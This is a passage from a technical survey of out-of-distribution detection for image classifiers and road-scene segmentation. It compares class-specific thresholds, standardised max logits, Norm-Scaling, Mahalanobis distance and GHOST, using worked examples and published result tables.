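Ding and colleagues compared the three approaches on ImageNet with a 90% target. The first three result columns give the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's actual rate and 90%:

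| Examples per class | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Clusters | Labels per set, separate | Labels per set, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 354 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 23 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

With 10 examples per class, separate thresholds gave less even results across classes than a single threshold, and they matched cluster thresholds only at 75. The paper recommends one threshold when most classes have fewer than about 10 examples, cluster thresholds between roughly 20 and 75, and separate thresholds when even the rarest class has at least 100. These figures apply to a 10% error target. A 5% cut-off depends on half as many examples in the tail, so it probably needs about twice as much data for the same relative precision. The experiments also contained no OOD inputs, so they don't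 show how pooling classes affects missed detections. Two classes with similar ID scores can attract quite different OOD inputs.

Some datasets are too sparse even for clusters. In Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, the median class has three held-out examples. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates thresholds for classes with no held-out examples at all. It fits a regression to classes with enough data, then uses it to predict how far each threshold should move from the shared one, based on the length of the class's weight vector, its bias, the angles to nearby weight vectors and the class's frequency.

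Applying the full predicted correction did serious harm, because one badly predicted class can determine the worst result, so the method applies only about a tenth of it. On 300 ImageNet classes without held-out examples, this raised the share of correct prediction sets in the worst class by 5.8 percentage points (uncertainty interval 0.6 to 11.0), while the average set size stayed the same. The gain was 1.9 points on Pl@ntNet-300K and zero on iNaturalist-2018. The method guarantees only the overall rate on classes with held-out data, not the rate in any single class. With fewer than about 35 test examples per class, Octadion and colleagues could not detect an improvement in the worst class, even when they chose thresholds using the test labels.

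Another option when data is scarce is to learn the thresholds during training. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) learns a threshold for each class from a few in-distribution examples and artificial OOD samples. These thresholds depend partly on how well the artificial samples represent real OOD inputs.

### What the guarantees leave out

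A conformal guarantee limits false rejections but not missed detections. A detector that rejected 5% of inputs at random would satisfy a 5% guarantee in every class and miss 95% of OOD inputs. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) acknowledges this limit and another that arises from combining detectors. Its method accepts an input only if three detectors, each with a threshold set for 5% false rejections, all accept it. If the three wrongly reject different inputs, their combined false rejection rate can reach 15%.

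Exchangeability can also fail in ordinary use. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) notes that successive steps in a robot's predicted path depend on earlier ones, and therefore calibrates on whole trajectories. Neighbouring pixels in road-scene segmentation are also strongly related, so a million held-out pixels from twenty images can give a much less reliable threshold than a million independent examples.

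P-values are also easy to misread as error probabilities. A p-value measures only how often familiar inputs score this low or lower, so finding the probability of an error also requires information about the mistaken cases. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a classifier for the spectra of short-lived events such as supernovae, describes one minus the classifier's p-value as the probability that a prediction is wrong. In the example, an input assigned to A with a maximum logit of 9 has a p-value of about 0.067, so one minus the p-value is about 93.3%. If 1% of the inputs assigned to A are OOD, the probability that this one is OOD is 2.7%.

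Error rates can be equal across predicted classes but still vary within a class. Sasli and colleagues found that calibrating by predicted class alone gave too little coverage for spectra with high anomaly scores, where astronomers would most want to rely on it. They therefore calibrated separately for each combination of predicted class and anomaly-score level. This made coverage uniform across those levels but split the held-out data into even smaller groups.

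Some OOD inputs also look typical of the class they are assigned to. The ASTRANet classifier labelled 10 of 11 blazars, a type of active galaxy absent from its training data, as cataclysmic variables, which are binary stars. Its average confidence was 0.79, and the blazars' features lay close to the centre of that class. A threshold on confidence or on distance from the class centre strict enough to reject the blazars would also have rejected many genuine cataclysmic variables.

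## Standardising scores with class statistics

A single cut-off can work for all classes if the detector first compares each score with the usual scores for its predicted class. Jung and colleagues do this by turning the maximum logit into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below a mean. They call the result the standardised max logit (SML). The method has three steps:

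1. Run the trained network on its training images and record the maximum logit and predicted class of every pixel.
2. Group the pixels by predicted class and compute the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the maximum logits in each group.
3. For each new pixel, subtract the mean of its predicted class and divide by that class's standard deviation:

$$\text{SML}(x) = \frac{z_{\max}(x) - \mu_{\hat{y}(x)}}{\sigma_{\hat{y}(x)}}$$

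The detector rejects a pixel if its SML falls below a global threshold. It needs no extra training or OOD examples. Standardisation cannot change the label because the network has already chosen it.

In the earlier pair, the OOD input's score of 9 in class A becomes $(9 - 12)/2 = -1.5$, and the ID input's score of 6 in class B becomes $(6 - 7)/1 = -1$. The ID input now correctly ranks higher.

A threshold of $t$ on SML is equivalent to the class-specific thresholds $\lambda_c = \mu_c + t\,\sigma_c$. With $t = -1.645$ these are 8.71 for A and 5.36 for B, the same thresholds that rejected 5% of each class before. But SML ranks inputs in the same order as class percentiles only if the score distributions of all classes have the same shape, apart from their means and standard deviations. A and B meet this condition because both are normal. Exponential distributions, which have one long tail,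 give different false rejection rates at the same SML:

| Distribution of the class's scores | ID inputs with SML below −1.645 | ID inputs with SML below −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 0.13% |
| Exponential, long tail of low scores | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Exponential, long tail of high scores | 0% | 0% |

A long tail of low scores is plausible when a predicted class includes misclassified inputs, which tend to score lower than correct ones.

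### Results on road scenes

Jung and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network built on a ResNet-101, on the street photographs of the Cityscapes dataset and tested it on three datasets. Fishyscapes Lost & Found shows 37 types of real obstacles in 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images. Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from another photo collection. Road Anomaly has 60 web photographs of hazards such as animals and rocks. The measures were AUROC, average precision and the false rejection rate at 95% detection.

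The full method adds two spatial steps. Pixels where one predicted class meets another tend to have low scores, so boundary suppression replaces their scores with averages from nearby pixels away from the boundary, working inwards in four passes. Dilated smoothing then replaces each score with a weighted average of 49 pixels spread over a 37-by-37 window. Results on the Lost & Found validation images separate the effects of the steps:

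| Score | AUROC | Average precision | False rejection at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 92.00% | 18.77% | 38.13% |
| SML | 96.54% | 27.61% | 15.46% |
| SML and boundary suppression | 96.82% | 31.63% | 14.58% |
| SML and dilated smoothing | 96.70% | 36.00% | 15.65% |
| SML and both steps | 96.89% | 36.55% | 14.53% |

Standardisation alone produced about half of the total gain in average precision and 96% of the reduction in false rejections. The false rejection rate is still high for a car. If obstacles filled 1% of an image, a detector using SML would reject about 16 ordinary pixels for each obstacle pixel it caught, compared with about 40 for the maximum logit.

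The spatial steps help only after standardisation. With raw maximum logits, they lowered average precision by 1.45 percentage points and raised the false rejection rate by 2.60 points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to averaging scores that mean different things in different classes. At a boundary between A and B, averaging the typical scores of 12 and 7 gives 9.5, which is low for A and high for B. SML itself has no settings to tune, but the researchers chose the number of passes and the smoothing window's spacing for the spatial steps on these same validation images, so the gains from those steps may be slightly overstated.

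The other comparisons with the maximum logit use the full method, so they do not isolate the effect of standardisation:

| Test | Average precision, maximum logit | Average precision, full method | False rejection, maximum logit | False rejection, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 27.99% | 48.67% | 28.50% | 16.75% |
| Road Anomaly | 24.44% | 25.82% | 64.85% | 49.74% |
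| Lost & Found, ResNet-50 | 8.95% | 18.54% | 48.99% | 19.57% |
| Lost & Found, MobileNetV2 | 7.15% | 16.95% | 36.24% | 16.63% |
| Lost & Found, ShuffleNetV2 | 8.67% | 14.42% | 45.36% | 23.17% |

On Road Anomaly, the false rejection rate fell by 15 points but average precision barely rose, so the pixels scored as most anomalous still included many ordinary ones. Average precision depends on the balance between ordinary and unexpected pixels, so its values are comparable only within a dataset. Jung and colleagues use it as their main measure because they consider it unaffected by that imbalance.

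False rejections also damage the segmentation, because every rejected pixel loses its class label. Mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, was 80.3% on Cityscapes validation images before any rejection. With cut-offs set to catch 95% of the Lost & Found obstacle pixels, it dropped to 26.2% for the maximum logit but only to 68.7% for the full method. Standardisation added less than a millisecond to the network's 60.5 milliseconds per image, and the full method added about 14.5 milliseconds.

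### SML in later comparisons

Newer studies mostly use SML as a baseline, and its results vary widely between them. *OoDDINO* (2025), which presents a detector for road scenes, reports an average precision of 22.7% for SML on Lost & Found, compared with 60.6% for SynBoost and 41.3% for Meta-OoD, two methods from 2021 that need additional training. On Fishyscapes Static the three were much closer, at 66.7% for SML, 66.4% for SynBoost and 72.9% for Meta-OoD. SML scored lower on Lost & Found than in its original validation results but higher on Static, possibly because the newer figures come from a different segmentation network. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how a network's maximum logits are distributed.

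SML did far worse on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark of road hazards. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its false rejection rate at 95% detection was 91.3% on the obstacle images and 84.1% on the anomaly images. A random score would give about 95%. DenseHybrid, which retrains the network with examples of unfamiliar objects, had rates of 0.7% and 52.7%. Standardisation cannot help if the maximum logit ranks pixels badly within each predicted class. Means and standard deviations from Cityscapes may also fit photographs from other places poorly.

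### Why class thresholds helped less in image classification

Guarrera and colleagues found that class-specific thresholds had little effect on missed detections for most image classifiers but increased missed detections on ImageNet. SML is also a set of class-specific thresholds, so its gains on road images must come from differences in the data or in how the researchers measured success.

One such difference is which classes the model assigns OOD inputs to. Class-specific thresholds help most when it assigns many of them to high-scoring classes. Jung and colleagues observed that unexpected objects the model labelled as road could have higher maximum logits than pixels that really showed a train.

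The measure matters too. Guarrera and colleagues counted missed detections at 95% acceptance, whereas Jung and colleagues counted false rejections at 95% detection. The example of A and B, with the same score distributions as before and equal numbers of ID inputs, gives these results:

| OOD inputs assigned to A | Missed detection at 95% acceptance, maximum logit | Missed detection at 95% acceptance, SML | False rejection at 95% detection, maximum logit | False rejection at 95% detection, SML |
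|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.8% | 22.4% | 61.8% | 25.4% |
| 5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 10.5% |
| 0% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 8.8% |

When 5% of OOD inputs are assigned to A, SML is worse than the maximum logit by one measure and better by the other. But the choice of measure cannot explain the whole gain on Lost & Found, because AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, also rose there.

Class imbalance among pixels can increase or reduce the gain from standardising. Suppose OOD inputs are split evenly between A and B. If 90% of ID inputs belong to B, the maximum logit's false rejection rate at 95% detection rises to 92%, because nearly all of B falls below the threshold. If 90% belong to A, the rate is 31%. SML has a rate of 25% in both cases, so its advantage is larger when the common classes have low logits. The maximum logit rejected 38% of ordinary pixels on Lost & Found, so the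 false rejections probably extended beyond the rarest classes.

Neither study directly tests any of these explanations. Jung and colleagues' plots of scores by predicted class support the first, but do not establish how much of the gain it explains. The effect of pixel imbalance is untested. A direct test would compare the maximum logit and SML on the same network at both cut-offs, and count the ID and OOD pixels assigned to each class.

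### Rescaling every logit before the softmax

In Norm-Scaling, Ravikumar and Roy standardise every logit, not only the largest. They call a logit an "angular similarity" because it measures how well an input's features match a class's weight vector, although it also depends on the lengths of both vectors. Norm-Scaling computes the mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ of each output unit over all training images, whatever class the network predicts. It then replaces each logit $z_k$ with $(z_k - m_k)/s_k$ and computes MSP from the new logits.

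In the earlier ten-class example, the output units for A and B had means of 1.2 and 0.7 and standard deviations of 3.78 and 2.33. Norm-Scaling turns their typical winning logits of 12 and 7 into 2.9 and 2.7. Subtracting the means alone left a gap of 4.5, so most of the reduction comes from dividing by the standard deviations. A unit with higher winning logits also has a larger standard deviation, because its logit falls further when another class wins.

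Norm-Scaling can also correct the order of the earlier pair of inputs. The margin between A and B falls from 3 to 1.80 for the ID input, but from 5 to 0.65 for the OOD input. However, rescaling every logit can change the predicted class. If an input has logits of 5 for A and 4 for B, the rescaled logits are 1.0 and 1.4, so the prediction changes from A to B. A developer can avoid this by taking the label from the original logits and using the rescaled ones only for rejection.

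Norm-Scaling can also create differences between classes when their frequencies are uneven. If class A made up 1% of the training images instead of 10% and its winning logits stayed the same, its output unit would have a standard deviation of only 1.57, and its typical winning logit after rescaling would be 7.6 instead of 2.9.

Ravikumar and Roy tested the method on ResNet-18 networks trained on four datasets, with five training runs for each. Two of the OOD datasets consisted of random noise. The last two columns leave these out:

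| Training data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Norm-Scaling | AUROC without noise, MSP | AUROC without noise, Norm-Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.34% | 93.92% | 83.85% | 92.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.45% | 89.31% | 71.95% | 85.04% |
| SVHN | 92.35% | 91.81% | 92.36% | 91.46% |
| TinyImageNet | 55.10% | 79.38% | 60.18% | 71.33% |

The largest gain was on Gaussian noise with the CIFAR-100 network, where AUROC rose from 26% to 100%. Gains on photographs were smaller but substantial, except for the SVHN network.

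These gains may come from adapting to unlabelled OOD inputs, which ordinary MSP does not do, rather than from correcting class scales. Norm-Scaling updates its means and standard deviations after every test input, and the researchers mixed ID and OOD inputs at random in the test stream. For the CIFAR networks, the OOD scene photographs from Places365 outnumbered the ID test images by more than three to one. If noise images produce logits similar to one another, subtracting an average that includes many of them would remove part of the pattern that makes the network confident about them. Freezing the statistics after training would separate this effect from the class correction.

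As printed, the update formula divides the sum of the previous mean and the new logit by a steadily growing number, so the mean would shrink towards zero. The intended formula was probably an ordinary running average.

Ravikumar and Roy also compare Norm-Scaling with what they call multiple thresholds. They compute AUROC separately for each predicted class and average the results with equal weight. The average was 86.81% for CIFAR-10, 75.42% for CIFAR-100, 93.98% for SVHN and 66.13% for TinyImageNet. It was higher than ordinary MSP for all four datasets, but higher than Norm-Scaling only for SVHN. This average would equal the AUROC of class percentiles only if OOD inputs were spread evenly over the predicted classes, and the earlier results for SVHN images suggest that they can be heavily concentrated in some classes.

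### Subtracting a class's average confidence

A simpler correction works on the softmax probabilities. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, take the average probability $\bar p_k$ that a network gives to class $k$ on examples labelled as $k$. They subtract it from the probability of that class for each input:

$$\tilde{p}_k \propto p_k - \bar p_k$$

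They then rescale the differences into a probability distribution. Some differences may be negative, but adding the largest class average to all of them before rescaling removes the negative values.

Suppose a two-class network has average probabilities of 0.98 for A and 0.80 for B. An input assigned to A has an MSP of 0.90, and one assigned to B has an MSP of 0.78. The rescaling just described changes these to 0.76 and 0.81, so the input assigned to B now has the higher score. The correction adjusts for each class's average probability but not for differences in spread. It can also change the label. An input with probabilities of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B is relabelled B, because 0.45 is closer to B's average than 0.55 is to A's.

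Kuan and Mueller designed and tested the adjustment for finding mislabelled examples in training data. They ranked images by the probability a Swin Transformer assigned to the given label, then examined the 100 most suspicious. Without the adjustment, label errors in a dataset of Roman numerals were 5.78 times as common among these 100 images as in the whole dataset. The adjustment raised this figure to 6.24. On food photographs it lowered the figure from 4.99 to 4.34, and on three versions of CIFAR-10 it made no difference.

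The paper concludes that the adjustment does not reliably improve detection of label errors, although it may help give errors in different classes equal attention. The results are only indirect evidence about OOD detection, where a new input has no given label to check. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) calibrates probabilities, bringing them closer to observed accuracy, as an alternative to centring each class's confidences.

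*Back to the Basics* (2022), a separate OOD study by the same two researchers, suggests that correcting probabilities can improve detection only to a limited extent. In all 12 combinations of network and datasets, unadjusted MSP had a lower AUROC than the average distance to the nearest training examples in feature space.

### Standardising by rank

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* presents ATLI, which standardises logits by rank instead of by class. It sorts each input's logits from highest to lowest and computes a mean and standard deviation for each rank over the training images. Every maximum logit is then standardised with the same two numbers, so the OOD input with a maximum of 9 still scores higher than the ID input with a maximum of 6.

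The purpose is to combine ranks that have different typical values. If $z'_{(i)}$ is the standardised logit at rank $i$, the score is

$$S = z'_{(1)} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i\, z'_{(i)}$$

where $M$ is a set of lower ranks that separate training images from artificial OOD samples. The sign $s_i$ is positive if training images have a higher average logit at that rank, and negative otherwise. The researchers made the artificial samples by blending pairs of training images and by drawing unusual feature vectors. On ImageNet, $M$ contained 100 of the 1,000 ranks.

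Averaged over six networks and six OOD datasets, ATLI had an AUROC of 86.9% and an FPR95 of 47.8%, compared with 81.9% and 54.5% for the maximum logit. ATLI's AUROC was almost unchanged when the number of training images used to set it up fell from 100,000 to 1,000. Class standardisation could not work with so little data, because 1,000 ImageNet images provide only about one per class.

The lower ranks might reduce some class differences indirectly. If inputs assigned to one class have all their logits raised by the same amount, negative signs on the lower ranks can cancel part of the increase. But the study does not measure this, so we can infer little from its gains about class logit scales.

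### When class statistics mislead

A very small standard deviation can turn a trivial difference into an extreme score. If a class's maximum logit had a standard deviation of 0.01 on the training images, an input only 0.05 below the mean would get an SML of −5. Adding 0.5 to every class's standard deviation would change this score to −0.1. The earlier pair would then score −1.2 for the OOD input and −0.67 for the ID input, which is still the correct order. But the constant has to be chosen for the network, because a large one leaves more of the differences between classes uncorrected.

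Means and standard deviations are unreliable for rare classes. When an SML threshold meant to reject 5% of a class is estimated from 50 independent, normally distributed examples, its actual false rejection rate varies by about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a threshold based on the observed percentile. With only 10 examples, the percentile method cannot set a 5% threshold without rejecting too many inputs on average. SML can still estimate one by assuming a distribution, but an error of one standard deviation in that estimate would put the actual rate at roughly 1.7% or 12%. If the distribution is skewed, some error remains even with a large sample.

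Correlated pixels make the problem worse in road scenes. If trains appear in only a few training images, their thousands of pixels can give statistics that look precise but do not fit trains in new images.

Class means computed on training images can also be too high for new images. If this lowered every class's SML on new ID inputs by the same amount, the developer could lower the global threshold to compensate. The error is more harmful when it differs between classes. Suppose the mean for B is 8 on training images but 7 on new ones, while the statistics for A stay the same. The ID input in the earlier pair then has an SML of −2 instead of −1, which again puts it below the OOD input at −1.5.

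Held-out images avoid this inflation if every class has enough of them. Kuan and Mueller instead split the data into five parts and score each part with a network trained on the other four. For SML, this would require training five networks, whose logit scales might differ from those of the network in use.

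## Comparing an input with a profile of its predicted class

Standardising the maximum logit corrects its scale but adds no information about the input. A logit reduces the whole feature vector to one number, so very different feature vectors can produce the same logit. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. Its features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit, and no score computed from the logits can detect these changes.

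In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) use one ImageNet class in a large transformer to illustrate the problem. They compared 40 images of the class with the OOD images that the network assigned to it most confidently. The average logits were close, at 8.96 and 8.14, but the feature vectors looked clearly different. The class's weights were near zero for many features, so unusual values of those features hardly affected its logit.

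In a small example, suppose that class A's logit is twice the first feature, class B's logit equals the second, and a third feature affects neither. Familiar inputs in A have mean features of (6, 3, 2), each with a standard deviation of 1. This gives A the same logit scale as before, a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. The network assigns both of these inputs to A:

| | ID input, features (5, 3, 3) | OOD input, features (6, 3, 8) |
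|---|---|---|
| Logits (A, B) | 10, 3 | 12, 3 |
| SML | −1 | 0 |
| MSP | 0.9991 | 0.9999 |
| Distance from A's mean features | 1.4 | 6 |

Both logits of the OOD input are exactly typical of A, so MSP and SML rank it above the ID input. Its third feature is six standard deviations above A's mean, but a detector can identify this only if it has stored A's typical feature values.

### OpenMax, Mahalanobis distance and KL matching

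OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, stores the mean feature vector of each class and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the distances between that mean and the class's most distant training examples. For a new input, it measures the distance to the means of the highest-scoring classes and converts each distance into a probability that the input lies outside the class. It then moves a corresponding part of each of these classes' scores to an extra "unknown" class. The developer must choose a distance measure and the number of extreme examples to fit, and a few mislabelled training images can distort the fit.

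Mahalanobis distance uses the class means $m_c$ and, in its usual form, one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The detector rejects an input if its features $h$ are too far from every mean:

$$d(x)^2 = \min_c \,(h - m_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - m_c)$$

The distance gives less weight to deviations in directions where familiar features vary a lot. Because all classes share $\Sigma$, inputs from classes that vary more than average still tend to have larger distances. A separate matrix for each class would correct this, but an ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, too few to estimate an invertible matrix for 2,048 features.

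Even the shared version can fail. Hendrycks and colleagues got numerical errors when they tried it with 1,000 classes. *Open Horizons* (2025), a comparison of three frozen networks, reports AUROCs of 48% for the method on a ResNet-50 and 49% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, slightly worse than chance. On a CLIP model, the method reached 88%, compared with 84% for MSP. Scaling feature vectors to the same length often helps. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the scaled version beat the unscaled one in 93% of comparisons on one convolutional network and 61% on a transformer.

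KL matching stores a typical set of softmax probabilities for each class. Hendrycks and colleagues grouped held-out images by predicted class and averaged their softmax outputs to obtain a template $d_k$ for each class $k$. The detector compares a new input's probabilities $p$ with every template and uses the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\min_k \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{d_{k,j}}$$

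If the model usually divides its probability among three similar breeds when given photographs of one dog breed, the template for that breed has the same pattern. An ambiguous photograph can then match the template closely despite having a low MSP. But KL matching uses only the softmax output, so it would still accept the OOD input in the example.

On ImageNet, KL matching had an average AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 87.2% for the maximum logit. The gain came from computer-generated blobs, where Hendrycks and colleagues measured 99% for KL matching and 79% for the maximum logit. Without the blobs, the maximum logit was slightly better on average. The two methods tied at 85.8% on Places365.

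### How GHOST works

GHOST, short for Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique, combines a feature profile with the winning logit. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, compute the mean $m_{c,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{c,i}$ of every feature $i$ in every class $c$. They use only correctly classified training images, which limits the effect of mislabelled ones. For a new input assigned to class $c$, the detector adds up the absolute z-scores of its features and divides the winning logit by the total:

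$$s(x) = \sum_i \frac{|h_i - m_{c,i}|}{\sigma_{c,i}}, \qquad \gamma(x) = \frac{z_{\max}(x)}{s(x)}$$

GHOST accepts the input if $\gamma$ is above a global threshold. In the example, the ID input has a deviation of 2 and a score of $10/2 = 5$, while the OOD input has a deviation of 6 and a score of $12/6 = 2$. GHOST therefore correctly ranks the ID input above the OOD input.

GHOST divides feature deviations by the class's own standard deviations, which makes them comparable between classes, but it does not scale the winning logit by class. Suppose an ID input assigned to B has a typical logit of 7 and a deviation of 2, while an OOD input assigned to A has a logit of 12 and a deviation of 3. Their GHOST scores are 3.5 and 4, so the OOD input ranks higher even though its features are less typical of its predicted class.

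Adding features does not remove this effect. With 1,280 normally distributed features, a familiar input has an expected deviation of about 1,020 in either class. Dividing the mean logits of 12 and 7 by this number leaves their ratio unchanged. A class-specific threshold on $\gamma$ could correct the difference, but Rabinowitz and colleagues apply the same threshold to every class.

The paper justifies GHOST partly with a theorem about scores that fall as features move away from a class mean. GHOST's ratio does not always fall, because some deviations also raise the logit. In the example, the ratio is $12/7 = 1.71$ for features (6, 3, 9) but rises to $16/9 = 1.78$ for the more distant features (8, 3, 9). The evidence for GHOST therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

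### Detection and fairness on ImageNet

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested GHOST on networks that others had trained on ImageNet, mainly MAE-H, a large transformer, and ConvNeXtV2-H, a large convolutional network. They used ImageNet's validation images as ID data and four main sets of OOD images. Two of these, 21K-P Easy and 21K-P Hard, come from other classes in the larger ImageNet-21K collection. NINCO consists of photographs chosen to exclude objects from ImageNet's thousand classes, and OpenImage-O comes from a public image database.

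They also measured how evenly each detector treated the known classes. For each class, they calculated the share of images that the network labelled correctly and the detector accepted. They set the threshold so that the detector missed 10% of OOD images overall, then divided the standard deviation of the class shares by their mean. A lower value means more equal treatment. The table includes DenseNet-121, an older and less accurate network on which GHOST did worse:

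| Network and OOD data | AUROC: GHOST / MSP / maximum logit | Variation between classes: GHOST / MSP / maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| MAE-H, 21K-P Easy | 0.84 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.32 / 0.55 / 0.68 |
| MAE-H, 21K-P Hard | 0.81 / 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.36 / 0.60 / 0.61 |
| MAE-H, NINCO | 0.91 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.21 / 0.45 / 0.50 |
| MAE-H, OpenImage-O | 0.95 / 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.38 / 0.52 |
| DenseNet-121, 21K-P Easy | 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.79 | 0.38 / 0.59 / 0.51 |
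| DenseNet-121, 21K-P Hard | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.71 / 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121, NINCO | 0.82 / 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.32 / 0.51 / 0.49 |
| DenseNet-121, OpenImage-O | 0.89 / 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.28 / 0.44 / 0.35 |

With MAE-H and OpenImage-O, GHOST missed 26% of OOD images when it accepted 95% of ID images, compared with 52% for MSP and 49% for the maximum logit. The ConvNeXtV2-H results were similar, with an AUROC on OpenImage-O of 0.94 for GHOST, 0.88 for MSP and 0.87 for the maximum logit. NINCO may be the fairest of the four tests for comparing detectors. *COSTARR* cites research that found over 40% overlap between the 21K-P sets and ImageNet, which would make some correct acceptances count as missed detections.

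Results on DenseNet-121 were more mixed. GHOST's AUROC was below the maximum logit's on 21K-P Easy and only 0.01 above it on OpenImage-O. Rabinowitz and colleagues also measured the share of OOD inputs missed at the threshold where correct acceptance fell to 95% of the network's original accuracy. By that measure, MSP did better than GHOST on three of the four OOD sets, including NINCO, where MSP missed 53% and GHOST missed 55%.

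Better detection can make acceptance more even across classes, because a perfect detector would accept every ID image and leave only the variation in the classifier's accuracy. Part of GHOST's advantage on MAE-H may therefore come from separating ID and OOD images better overall. This cannot easily explain the DenseNet-121 result on 21K-P Easy, where GHOST had much less variation between classes than the maximum logit (0.38 compared with 0.51) despite a lower AUROC. GHOST probably treats classes more evenly, but comparing detectors at the same average rate of correct acceptance would be a better test.

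In a later study, *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) found support for GHOST on large image collections but not on small ones. The study is not fully independent of the GHOST paper, because Manuel Günther co-wrote both. They trained networks from scratch and treated some ImageNet classes as known and others as unknown. When they trained only on known classes, GHOST improved on MSP by about 1.5 points with either of two training methods. In the smaller CIFAR tests, only the maximum logit gave a substantial gain over MSP.

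GHOST can also worsen the performance of methods that train the network to give short feature vectors to examples of unknown classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that this training also shortened the features of similar known classes, making those classes harder to recognise. Scores that depend on feature length, including GHOST, could then increase the loss in performance. Adding an ordinary output class for the unknown examples avoided the problem and worked well with GHOST. The study's main analysis of class differences pools the scoring methods, so it does not confirm GHOST's fairness advantage.

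### Do the features follow normal distributions?

GHOST is named for the hypothesis that each feature is approximately normally distributed within each class. Rabinowitz and colleagues checked this with the Shapiro–Wilk test for normality. MAE-H required 1.28 million tests, one for each combination of its 1,280 features and 1,000 classes. After Holm's correction for multiple testing, 2.79% of these tests rejected normality. The rate was 3.13% for ConvNeXtV2-H, 0.56% for Swin-T and 8.27% for DenseNet-121.

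The paper describes the first two rates as expected at 95% confidence. That would be reasonable for uncorrected tests, which wrongly reject about 5% of normal distributions. Holm's correction limits the chance of any false rejection in the whole family of tests to 5%. If all 1.28 million distributions were normal, the most likely result would be no rejections, but about 35,700 were rejected. Even if the correction were applied separately to each class, only about 50 of the thousand classes would be expected to have any false rejections.

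The tests therefore provide strong evidence that some features are not exactly normal, but they do not establish that the other 97% are. Correcting for 1.28 million tests requires a p-value below about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for the first rejection, so many moderate departures from normality would go undetected. The tests also examine each feature separately, so they do not measure correlations between features. If ten features carry nearly the same information, GHOST counts one unusual property ten times.

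Exact normality matters less than the name suggests, because means, standard deviations and absolute z-scores can also be useful for other distributions. The log-density of independent normal features depends on squared z-scores, whereas a sum of absolute z-scores corresponds more closely to the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution.

Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that non-normal features may explain the weak DenseNet-121 results, and they recommend running the normality test before using GHOST. Across the four networks, however, there is no clear relationship between the test's rejection rate and GHOST's improvement over MSP. Swin-T had the lowest rejection rate, but its AUROC gain on NINCO was only 0.03, the same as DenseNet-121's. MAE-H gained 0.08, although its rejection rate was about five times Swin-T's. Testing GHOST on held-out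 ID images and a varied set of OOD images would be more useful than the normality test.

### Separating class correction from extra feature information

Unlike the maximum logit, GHOST uses information from the feature vector and measures it relative to each predicted class. Its experiments do not separate the effects of these two differences with an ablation (removing one part at a time), and they do not compare GHOST with SML on the same networks.

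In this comparison, k-NN uses feature vectors instead of logits and does not use class means. With MAE-H, its AUROC on OpenImage-O was 0.94, almost equal to GHOST's 0.95, and it did better than GHOST on 21K-P Easy, 0.86 to 0.84. Feature information alone can therefore produce gains of this size. But k-NN scored only 0.84 on NINCO and 0.70 on 21K-P Hard, compared with 0.91 and 0.81 for GHOST, so the class profile or the logit may matter more on those images.

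*COSTARR* comes closer to separating the parts. Its method compares both the raw features and the features multiplied by the predicted class's weights with their class averages. It then multiplies this similarity by the winning logit, after scaling all classes' logits by the same minimum and maximum. These results on NINCO measure the area under a curve of correct acceptance against missed detection, so they depend on classification accuracy as well as OOD detection:

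| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| MSP | 0.664 | 0.754 | 0.760 |
| PostMax | 0.624 | 0.773 | 0.784 |
| Similarity to class mean features, no logit | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of raw and weighted features, no logit | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Full COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

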